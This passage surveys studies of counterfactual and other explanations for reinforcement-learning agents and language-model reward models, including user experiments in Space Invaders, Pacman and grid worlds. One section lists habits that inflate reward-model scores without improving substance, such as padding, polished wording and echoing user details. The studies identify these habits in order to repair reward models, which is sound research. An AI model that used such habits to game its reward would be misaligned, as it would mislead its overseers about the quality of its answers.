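
The test environment is a small grid that represents a burning building. The agent earns 10 points for each of seven people it rescues and 1 point for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues trained an agent on these rewards, recorded 1,000 demonstrations and trained a network to infer the reward function from them. They then generated 1,000 pairs with each method.

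| | Monte Carlo search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.9 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average starting step, out of 75 | 21 | 20 | 43 |

The Monte Carlo search takes almost three times as long as "deviate and continue" for a 9% gain in quality. Both methods chose early starting points, when there were still people to rescue and the rewards varied more.

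### A neural network in place of a person

High-quality pairs are only useful if someone learns from them, so Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network on 800 pairs. For each trajectory, the network received 46 hand-designed features, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the nearest person. It learned to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference within each pair. They compared its predictions with the learned reward function on 600 unseen pairs from all three methods.

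The network learned most from the Monte Carlo pairs, less from the "deviate and continue" pairs, and much less from random ones. Even in the best case, its predictions had a correlation of at most about 0.60 with the true rewards, which means they accounted for about 36% of the variation in rewards. Wehner and colleagues mention too few examples, information lost in the 46 features, and a noisy reward function as possible reasons the correlation wasn't higher.

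Correlation suits this task because it ignores the scale of the predictions and any constant added to them. Wehner and colleagues argue that neither affects which behaviour a reward function favours. For added constants, this is true in their grid, where every episode lasts 75 steps, but not in general. In the example of the wet and dry routes, adding 1 point per step would cancel the penalty for walking, so the agent would take the dry route however small the penalty for water.

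Of the six criteria, validity was most strongly linked to what the network learned. Giving sparsity a high weight hardly helped and may have done harm, although the best set of weights happened to include a high sparsity weight. Neither result carries over easily to people, because a network can compare 46 features at once and process long trajectories easily. A person would have to discover the relevant features by watching, and watching 800 pairs would take almost seven hours at half a minute each.

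The experiment covers one learned reward function in one grid world, and no people took part. All three methods produced pairs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a counterfactual is more informative than two unrelated trajectories with their rewards. It also doesn't test whether people can use the pairs to notice where a learned reward function differs from what they wanted, which is the use Wehner and colleagues intend. One could test this by planting a known flaw, such as a reward for standing near people without rescuing them, and counting how many viewers find it.

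### Reward models for language models

Later work studies the reward functions used to train language models. A reward model is a network that scores a response to a prompt, and developers usually train it on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The score means little by itself, so *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward model scores one response higher than another.

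A language model rewrites both responses in a comparison along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. It makes the preferred response worse or the rejected one better, changing as few words as possible. A rewrite that flips the reward model's preference is a counterfactual, and one that doesn't is a semifactual. In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score but leaves it ahead, whereas adding encouragement to cheat puts it behind. For this comparison, the reward model is evidently more sensitive to harm than to vagueness.

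Some reward models have a built-in form of reward decomposition. They score aspects like correctness and verbosity separately and combine the scores, for instance as a weighted sum. Jiang and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why a response received its correctness score.

A fixed list of attributes can miss whatever nobody thought to include. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to propose its own explanations, such as "the reward model favours answers that break a process into steps". They test each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then train the language model further on which proposals passed both tests.

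The table shows the share of explanations that passed both tests on 300 unseen pairs of responses, with three explanations per pair. The last two columns are for the smallest of the three language models that He and colleagues trained.

| Reward model | 15 fixed attributes | GPT-4o, no special training | Before training on test results | After training on test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
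| Skywork | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Training on the results of counterfactual tests clearly helps, but more than half of the explanations still fail. The tests are also imperfect because a rewrite can change more than the intended behaviour. A language model asked to make an answer friendlier may also make it longer or correct a mistake. To address this, Reber and colleagues rewrite a response twice and correct for the side effects, as described by He and colleagues.

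In 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral, He and colleagues identified six habits that could raise a response's score without improving its substance, including padding, polished wording, repeating the user's own details and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. They then added such habits to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep scoring those responses below the better ones. For comparison, they trained copies of the models on the same amount of ordinary data. The table shows scores on two benchmarks of resistance to superficial features, where higher is better.

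| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. The explanations contributed more on JudgeBiasBench, at least for the two weaker reward models. On a test of general ability, the targeted training raised one model's score by 1.7 points and lowered the others' by 1.3 and 0.4.

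This is a more practical test than predicting rewards in a grid world, because the explanations led to a measurable repair. But language models wrote the explanations, produced the rewrites and judged the explanations, so the results don't show whether a person would understand a reward model better after reading them. He and colleagues also measured only the reward models, and did not train a language model on the corrected rewards to see how its answers would change.

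## How can one tell whether an explanation has helped?

Scores such as validity and sparsity measure properties of a counterfactual but don't show what a person learns from it. To measure learning, researchers give people a task that requires some knowledge of the agent. They compare the performance of people who saw the explanation with that of people who saw a different one or none.

| Task | What a correct answer shows | Correct by guessing |
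|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | The person can work out its choice in that state | 25% with four actions |
| Pick the agent's true continuation from several clips | The person recognises how it behaves over many steps | 33% with three clips |
| Find the faulty agent | The person notices that something is wrong, but not necessarily what | 50% with two agents |
| Name what the agent attends to | The person knows which objects affect it, but not how | 10% for choosing the right two of five objects |
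| Rank the agent's preferences | The person knows its priorities, but not how much it would give up for them | 50% for each pair, 17% for the full order of three |
| Choose an agent for a job | The person can foresee which agent will do better | 50% with two agents |

A score is stronger evidence of understanding when there are more questions and each is harder to guess correctly. Someone who guesses 14 actions, with four options each time, will get at least half right only about 4% of the time. But if the only question is which of two agents to choose, a guess will be right half the time, so a study that relies on this question needs many participants.

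The chance level isn't always clear from a published study. To test COViz, Amitai and colleagues asked participants which of two rewards a simulated driver prioritized. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, yet they describe average scores of 42% and 45% as better than random. Presumably there was a third answer, such as "equally", which would lower the chance level to 33%.

An explanation that helps someone with one task may not help with another. Suppose someone watches the grid-world agent cross an icy square and correctly concludes that it accepts a 5% risk of slipping to save four steps. If the short route had two icy squares, the agent would go around, but this person might well predict that it would cross. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes another case. Greydanus and colleagues added hint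 pixels to a game screen, and some agents learned to rely on them. Saliency maps helped people identify these agents. Someone who notices that an agent relies on the hints has good reason to reject it, but may still be unable to predict its next move.

Some tasks used to test explanations require hardly any insight into the agent. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which people predicted Pacman's next action and judged whether a saliency map belonged to the clip they had just watched. They could do the second task by comparing the positions of objects in the map and the clip.

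### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson and colleagues tested both description and prediction in one experiment. They built a game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects, some hostile and some friendly, and must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

The 124 participants came from a university, and none had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward decomposition as a set of bars, and one saw both. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, with a 25% chance of guessing right. They then saw its action and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions.

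The researchers scored the descriptions on four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given none (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, on a scale where a description containing all four ideas earned 100. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement.

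Some of this gain may come from participants repeating what the explanation showed them. The bars display expected points, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score had seen the bars. But the bars also helped eight participants find a real flaw that nobody else noticed. The agent expected large penalties for hitting friends even when it was attacking enemies, because random moves during training had sometimes hit friends.

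Explanations did not reliably improve people's predictions, and no group improved over the course of the 14 decisions. On four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than chance.

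Someone could understand the strategy and still get such a case wrong. A healthy fort offers more points but does more damage to the tank, so the best target depends on the tank's own health. Knowing that the agent prefers large, healthy targets isn't enough to tell which fort it will choose. Everyone who had seen only the reward bars got one of these decisions wrong. Similarly, the two routes in the grid world are worth 14.5 and 13 points, and a person can know exactly what the agent is weighing but be unable to work out the totals.

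Counting correct predictions also treats all mistakes alike. Confusing two actions of almost equal value is a smaller misunderstanding than expecting the agent to attack a friend. Researchers could weight each wrong prediction by the difference in Q-value between the predicted and actual actions.

A correct prediction may not require any understanding. When the map contained only one enemy, nearly everyone predicted the attack. The group without explanations is therefore a better baseline than the 25% chance level. An average over all 14 decisions would also hide that explanations made some decisions easier to predict and others harder.

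Part of the problem was overload. Having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, an earlier paper on the experiment (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), reported that people with both explanations also accounted for 17 of the 27 times someone ran out of time.

### Satisfaction, trust and accuracy

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing their understanding. On satisfaction and trust scales, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. On confidence scales, they rate how sure they are of their own answers. These ratings matter because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but the ratings can't replace a test of understanding.

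*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with performance. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgement with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

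In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgement from the explanation. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI. Everyone who received explanations saw both types.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
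| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

People who judged the meals themselves preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but explanations that showed similar meals made them significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes. Someone who chose between the two by asking users would have picked the worse one. The prediction task would not have shown this difference either, because people were equally accurate on that task with both explanations.

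Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it and follow the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision probably made them pay more attention to the explanations.

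Explanations can improve people's decisions without making them more accurate than the AI alone. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the AI.

Trust can also rise for bad reasons. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as they did with truthful ones that revealed the bias. For learned agents, too, the explanations people prefer are not always the ones that help them answer correctly. In one of the COViz studies, 53% of participants ranked last the format that produced the most correct answers.

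### Do counterfactuals help people predict simpler systems?

Psychologists have tested counterfactual explanations more carefully on simple decisions than anyone has on agents. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, used an app that calculates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses the person's weight and sex, how much and for how long they drank, and whether their stomach was full.

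In the first half of the study, each of 127 participants predicted the app's decision for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another read a causal explanation, "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and the third read only the outcome. In the second half, everyone predicted 40 new cases without feedback. The table shows the accuracy over both halves.

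| | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals significantly improved predictions compared with the outcome alone, but by fewer than two extra correct answers in 40. Accuracy did not differ significantly between counterfactual and causal explanations, although people found the counterfactuals significantly more satisfying and trustworthy. A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports this experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 people, and concludes that counterfactuals are slightly better than causal explanations.

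Even that small advantage may come from extra information. Readers can learn where the limit lies for John from "3 units instead of 4", but not from "because he drank 4 units". Four experiments published in 2023, with 720 people in total, largely removed this difference by using vaguer wording, such as "if she had drunk fewer units" and "because she drank many units".

In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. In the second, participants imagined that each case described themselves and decided whether they would drive. Overall, their decisions agreed with the app's more often after counterfactuals, though counterfactuals did better in 8 of the 16 cases and causal explanations in 6.

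Counterfactual explanations helped more when the person was under the limit, and causal explanations helped more when the person was over it. In both cases, the more helpful explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit, so mentioning a bad outcome may have mattered more than using a counterfactual.

In the last two experiments, the app was wrong every time. In one of them, people saw 16 of its decisions and then predicted only 42% of the next 16 correctly, less than the 50% expected from guessing. They evidently kept predicting the right answer instead of the app's answer. When the same cases were presented as decisions by an unfamiliar app for chemical safety, accuracy was 52%, close to chance. Neither type of explanation did better than the other.

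In tests with faulty agents, people who know the game may predict what a sensible player would do rather than what the agent will do. In one decision in the tank game, for example, the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city, and 77% of participants predicted wrongly. Many had expected the agent to deal with the threat, as they would have done.

The type of feature matters too. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, practice improved predictions based on the two-valued features, sex and a full stomach, but not those based on weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. If this carries over to agents, people should learn more easily from explanations about whether a ghost is present than from explanations about a small change in its distance.

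### Programs that stand in for people

Because studies with people are slow and expensive, some researchers use a simulated user instead, such as the neural network that Wehner and colleagues trained to predict rewards. A simulated user can answer thousands of questions with and without an explanation. If its answers are more accurate with the explanation, then the explanation contains usable information. This test can't show whether a person would notice that information, feel overwhelmed by it or come to trust the agent too much.

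Language models now often play this role in tests of other language models. These tests measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one answer lets someone predict the answers to changed questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

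*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor guess the model's answer to a changed question twice, first after seeing only the original question and the model's answer to it, then with the explanation added, so any improvement is due to the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells its simulated user not to assume that the model will answer correctly, an assumption people wrongly made with the faulty alcohol app. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, so one can be checked against the other.

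The newest result is discouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) tested explanations by two language models, one small and one large, on five simulated users of varying ability. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the users' predictions. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker users but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong, which presumably harmed the stronger users because they could already predict better from the transcript alone. The paper contrasts this with a positive result by Mayne and colleagues from the same year and suggests that the difference may lie in the tasks. A developer who tested the trained explanations on only one simulated user could have concluded that they helped or that they did harm, depending on the user chosen.

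## Do altered states help people understand an agent?

The main evidence comes from three experiments with people, each with a more demanding task than the last. Olson and colleagues (2021) asked people to find an agent with a blind spot, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked what each of three agents was pursuing, and Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) asked what an agent would do next.

### Realistic enough?

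Before testing whether their generated screens were useful, Olson and colleagues checked whether the screens looked real. Thirty people with no expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 screens from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten screens came from the game, ten from the full method, and ten from a reduced version without the encoder, discriminator and Wasserstein autoencoder. The average ratings were 4.97 for the real screens, 4.00 for those from the full method and 1.93 for those from the reduced version.

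Olson's group found no significant difference between the real screens and those from the full method (p = 0.458), but that doesn't show they were equally convincing. On this scale, 5 means "most parts real" and 4 means "more than half real", so people probably noticed flaws.

### An agent that can't see its own ship

In the second study, 60 people, about half of them undergraduates, compared two Space Invaders agents with almost the same average score. One was normal. The other had learned to play with the player's own ship masked out of its input. The study went as follows:

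1. Participants played the game and watched a video of each agent. They said which agent had a malfunction, or that they couldn't tell, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the shots, the ship or the barriers.
2. They studied 20 screens, ten per agent, in mixed order. Each came with an altered screen on which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a copy that highlighted the changes in blue. For each screen, they ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to.
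3. The program revealed which screens belonged to which agent and displayed a chart of each participant's own ticks. Participants then answered the questions about the malfunction again.

Half the participants saw generated screens. The other half saw real screens that a program picked from 25 million recorded frames. Among the frames where the agent took a different action, the program chose the one most similar to the original, according to the agent's internal description.

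| Answers out of 30 | Generated screens: before | Generated screens: after | Nearest real screens: before | Nearest real screens: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Right agent and right object | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

These counts are more reliable than the paper's significance tests, which contradict each other. According to one passage, the nearest real screens also made people significantly better at finding the flawed agent (p = 0.0009), even though the number of correct answers fell. A later passage gives p = 0.14 for that decrease.

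The gain from generated screens is convincing by itself. Only 13 people had not picked the right agent at first, so at most 13 switched to it, in which case three others switched away. If people were equally likely to switch in either direction, even that split would occur only about 2% of the time. The other group's drop from 19 to 14 could be chance, no matter which people changed their minds. But the gap between the groups after the explanations, 27 against 14, is too large to plausibly be chance.

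Naming the flaw was harder. Random guesses at both the agent and the object would be right 12.5% of the time, so about seven of the 60 people should have succeeded by luck after the videos, but nobody did. People evidently didn't suspect the ship, perhaps because an agent that plays well doesn't seem to lack information about its own position. The rise from none to 18 is therefore more impressive than a comparison with guessing suggests.

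The nearest real screens were realistic but often very different from the original. Even among 25 million frames, the closest match might contain many more or fewer aliens, or come from just after the game had reset. Participants complained that they couldn't tell which changes mattered. For this task, being close to the original was evidently more useful than being free of flaws.

All 60 participants nevertheless said the explanations were useful, including those in the group whose answers got worse. Many also said the chart of their own ticks helped. Both groups had the chart and put similar effort into the screens, so neither the chart nor effort can explain the difference between the groups. But the generated screens might help less without the chart, the highlights and the requirement to spend at least 30 seconds on each screen.

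### Why the flaw suits the method

The ship never moves in the screens generated for the flawed agent, while the aliens, shots and barriers change from screen to screen. A participant who ticks whatever changes will therefore rarely tick the ship, and its bar in the final chart will be short.

This follows from the method's encoder, which discards information that indicates the agent's action and keeps the rest. The position of a ship that the agent can't see should reveal little about what the agent will do, so the encoder can keep it. The generator then draws the ship in the same place whatever action the user asks about. In a real screen from another moment, the ship is usually somewhere else, which hides the fact that the agent can't see it.

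Other flaws would have made a worse test. When Olson and colleagues hid half the screen, the agent stayed in the visible half, which was obvious without an explanation. An agent that couldn't see shots spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. With the aliens hidden, the researchers couldn't train an agent to play well. The ship was the one object whose absence was hard to detect from the agent's play. They chose the flaw for that reason, but it also happened to be easy to see in their pictures.

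The same pictures might not reveal the flaw in an agent that sees everything but reacts badly. If an agent moved towards enemy shots instead of away from them, the shots would still change in the altered screens, and the chart of ticks would look normal. To notice the flaw, a person would have to work out how the shots affected the action, and the study didn't test whether people can do that.

People may not need accurate explanations to find a blind spot. When Huber and colleagues later tested the method on the same flawed agent, its screens led the agent to take the intended action no more often than chance. If the screens in the 2021 study were no better, most of their captions were false. But the screens still showed that the ship stayed put, which was all participants needed to know.

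### What is each Pacman agent after?

Huber and colleagues wanted a test that people couldn't pass by finding an object that never changes. They trained three Pacman agents on different rewards. The first was rewarded with the standard game score, in which eating ghosts that have turned blue earns the most. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. All three see the whole screen but try to do different things.

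Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five important moments from each agent's play. One group saw only the original screens and the agent's actions. The other two groups also saw an altered version of each screen, generated by Olson and colleagues' method for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other. Both of these groups could use a slider to fade from the original to the altered version.

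They then chose the one or two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point for choosing the object that the agent's reward emphasised, either alone or with Pacman. Picking at random among all the single objects and pairs would earn about 0.3 points over the three agents.

| | No explanation | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
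|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| People after exclusions | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

With explanations from GANterfactual-RL, people identified the goals of 55% of the agents, compared with 27% without explanations. GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.001) and the older method (p = 0.038).

The evidence that the older method helps is weaker. Huber and colleagues predicted that its frequent failures would mislead people, so they tested only whether the group without explanations did better. That group instead scored lower, at 0.80 compared with 1.18 (p = 0.953 for the predicted direction). A two-sided test would give p of roughly 0.09, so the gain may be real but could easily be chance. Huber and colleagues still conclude that even the older method's counterfactuals improved understanding.

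The exclusions make the groups harder to compare. Huber and colleagues removed people who wrote nonsense, hurried through the study or never looked at an altered screen. The last rule couldn't apply to the group without explanations, which lost nobody. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven of its 30 members, leaving fewer than the 28 people the researchers had calculated they needed. Its members also had the most favourable attitude to AI of the three groups.

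If all seven excluded people had scored zero, the average for GANterfactual-RL would fall from 1.65 to 1.27. That would still be well above the 0.80 average of the group without explanations, but only slightly above the older method's average. Because the study left out people who ignored the altered screens, it measures the benefit to people who look at the explanations, which is probably greater than the benefit of offering them to everyone.

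Some participants may also have understood the agent with the standard rewards better than their scores suggest. Pacman has to eat a power pill before the ghosts turn blue, so someone could reasonably say that this agent cares about both power pills and blue ghosts, but that answer received no points.

Huber and colleagues compare their result with two similar studies of other explanations. In one, people with saliency maps earned 37% of the possible points and did no better than people without them. In the other, people who saw reward decomposition earned 60%. Huber and colleagues report 50% for GANterfactual-RL, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The comparisons are rough because each study had different participants, but they suggest that people do nearly as well with altered screens as with reward decomposition, and altered screens don't require a specially designed reward.

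### Knowing the goal but choosing the wrong agent

After the first task, participants saw pairs of agents and said which agent in each pair they would want to play for them to get a high score, and which to survive for a long time. They could review the same screens and what they had written about each agent. Neither kind of altered screen significantly improved their choices.

The agents' actual results suggest a reason.

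| Agent's reward | Average game score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game score | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Staying alive | 944 | 6,490 |

The agent that tries to stay alive survives about nine times as long as the others but has the lowest score. Huber and colleagues point out that people often assume a player who lasts longer will collect more points. Someone could correctly recognise that this agent avoids ghosts and then wrongly choose it to score points. Altered screens can't be expected to prevent this mistake, because it comes from not knowing enough about Pacman rather than about the agent. Showing people the agents' average scores would have answered both questions directly.

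Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. After the first task, the average was 3.77 without altered screens and 3.20 with those from the older method, a significant difference (p = 0.004). After the second task, the averages were 3.75 and 3.14. Huber and colleagues report only that GANterfactual-RL did not increase satisfaction. But they again tested only for an increase, and their p-value of 0.996 for the first task suggests that the GANterfactual-RL group, which learned the most, was also less satisfied than the group without altered screens, which learned the least.

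Some participants blamed visual artefacts, and one wrote that the altered screens were somewhat helpful but would have worked better with fewer of them. Huber and colleagues also suspect that the screens took more mental effort to interpret, although the groups spent about the same time on the tasks. Captions that stated the wrong action might also have contributed. At the success rates measured for these agents, about eight of the 15 altered screens from GANterfactual-RL would have produced the stated action, compared with only three or four from the older method.

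### Predicting moves in a grid world

Of the three studies, only RACCER's tested whether people could predict an agent's actions. Olson and colleagues decided against such a test because Anderson and colleagues had found that people often predict actions poorly even with explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic ran the RACCER study in their grid world with the dragon, which has simpler rules than an Atari game.

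Two agents were trained with different preferences. Agent A takes longer routes with lower penalties, while agent B finishes as fast as possible. The difference is clearest at a wall, which A walks around and B chops through despite the high penalty.

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Of these, 58 saw altered states from GANterfactual-RL and 63 saw states from RACCER. For each agent, participants studied ten states, each shown with the agent's action and two altered versions, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states shown without explanations. After doing this for both agents, they said which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly.

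| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70.9% | 76.2% | 17% |
| Correct choice of agent | 58.6% | 53.2% | 50% |

The difference in predictions is statistically significant (p = 0.0185) but amounts to about one more correct answer in 20. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that RACCER's explanations help people understand and predict agents better than GANterfactual-RL's do. Their study doesn't show whether either method is better than no altered states at all, because every group saw them.

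The guessing rate can't replace such a group, because anyone who knows the rules can predict that an agent with a clear line to the dragon will shoot, and even without altered states people would have seen ten examples of each agent's actions. In Gajcin and colleagues' 2024 study of semifactuals, which also explained why an agent didn't chop or shoot, people who saw explanations from the classifier method S-GEN predicted 69% of actions correctly. People may therefore reach about 70% in this game with almost any explanation, and perhaps with none.

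It is also unclear whether RACCER did better because its states are reachable or because it has a validity filter, which GANterfactual-RL lacks. Without a filter, a participant may see a state captioned "here the agent would shoot" when the agent would do something else there, and so learn a false rule. A study could separate these explanations by running the agent on every state from GANterfactual-RL, showing participants only those where the agent takes the action in the caption, and repeating the comparison.

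The choice of states probably narrowed the gap. Gajcin and Dusparic apparently kept only states whose altered versions were possible under the rules, which hid one of GANterfactual-RL's weaknesses. They also had to modify the program that selects important moments, because the original returned mostly states in which the agent should simply shoot, and predicting that action would have required little insight.

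The answers about preferences were close to guessing in both groups. The percentages correspond to 68 correct answers out of 116 with GANterfactual-RL and 67 out of 126 with RACCER, which is not a significant difference. Surprisingly, people could predict three quarters of the agents' moves but couldn't tell which agent was thrifty. One likely reason is that both agents do the same thing in most situations. A person can earn many points by predicting moves towards the dragon and shots at it, but these don't show how the agent weighs time against cost. Only states with a wall in the way show that, and the published description doesn't specify how many of the ten states had one.

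Gajcin and Dusparic also asked participants to rate the explanations on seven qualities. Participants found RACCER's explanations significantly more useful, detailed and complete than those from GANterfactual-RL, but not significantly more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The result for "actionable" (p = 0.07) is a little disappointing, since RACCER looks for states that someone could bring about. With seven comparisons, some differences may appear by chance, and only the difference in usefulness (p = 0.006) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

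### From noticing an object to predicting an action

Altered states seem to help less as a task demands more exact knowledge. People could find the blind agent just by noticing that one object never changed. To identify a Pacman agent's goal, they had to judge which of several changing objects mattered most. To predict an action, they needed to know how a particular arrangement of objects leads to a particular move.

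An altered state can show that an object matters, but not exactly where the agent's behaviour switches. Suppose the agent turns back when a ghost is three squares away, and the altered state shows it continuing when the ghost is ten squares away. A person could then only guess what it would do at six squares. A second altered state with the ghost five squares away would narrow the range, but none of the three studies varied the number of altered states to see whether predictions improved.

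Altered states can also help simply by providing more examples. In RACCER's study, each training state came with two altered versions, so participants saw up to 30 situations per agent, each with the agent's action. A fair comparison group would see 30 ordinary states with the agent's actions. If that group predicted just as well, the extra examples would explain the benefit, and searching for counterfactuals would be unnecessary. The nearest real screens in the study by Olson and colleagues come closest to such a control. They didn't help people find the blind spot, but nobody has tested whether they help people predict the agent's actions.

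The studies also differed in how they were run. Participants in the Space Invaders study attended sessions in which a facilitator explained the altered screens step by step, and they had to spend at least half a minute on each. People in the other two studies worked online, where many failed attention checks or ignored the explanations. Some of the decline from one study to the next may be due to less careful participants. Comparing the tasks properly would require giving the same people all of them, with the same agents.

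### Studies since 2025

Nobody appears to have published a replication of any of the three experiments. In 2026, Gajcin and colleagues used only computed measures to compare GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER on the bike-sharing network. The largest new result comes from the world-model method of Singh and colleagues, whose agent makes coffee in a simulated kitchen.

Their 70 participants watched four videos in which the agent failed or worked inefficiently because someone had tampered with the kitchen. All participants also saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 of them saw each snapshot beside a drawing of what the agent had expected. To identify the cause, all participants chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right 6% of the time.

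| What the researchers did | Correct without drawings | Correct with drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe didn't need | 3% | 27% |
| Moved an object that it needed | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked an object that it needed | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object that it needed | 42% | 84% |
| All four cases | 27% | 65% |

All the differences were significant, and people with drawings took no longer to answer. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust in the agent and less mental effort, whereas the altered screens in the Pacman study had reduced satisfaction. The drawings were probably more satisfying because they nearly gave the answer. For example, people could tell that the stove had moved by comparing its position in the snapshot and the drawing.

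The main reason for caution is that each agent had trained in only one kitchen, so the drawings essentially showed that kitchen before the tampering. A photograph of the original kitchen might have worked as well, but no group in the study saw one. An agent trained in many kitchens would not have learned a single arrangement, and its drawings might be much harder to interpret. The rise in trust is not obviously a good sign either, because participants had just watched the agent fail to handle a moved object.

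In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared different explanations on a task similar to the one with the three Pacman agents. They trained Ms. Pacman agents to eat dots, to eat power pills and blue ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw one moment of play with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had.

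| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

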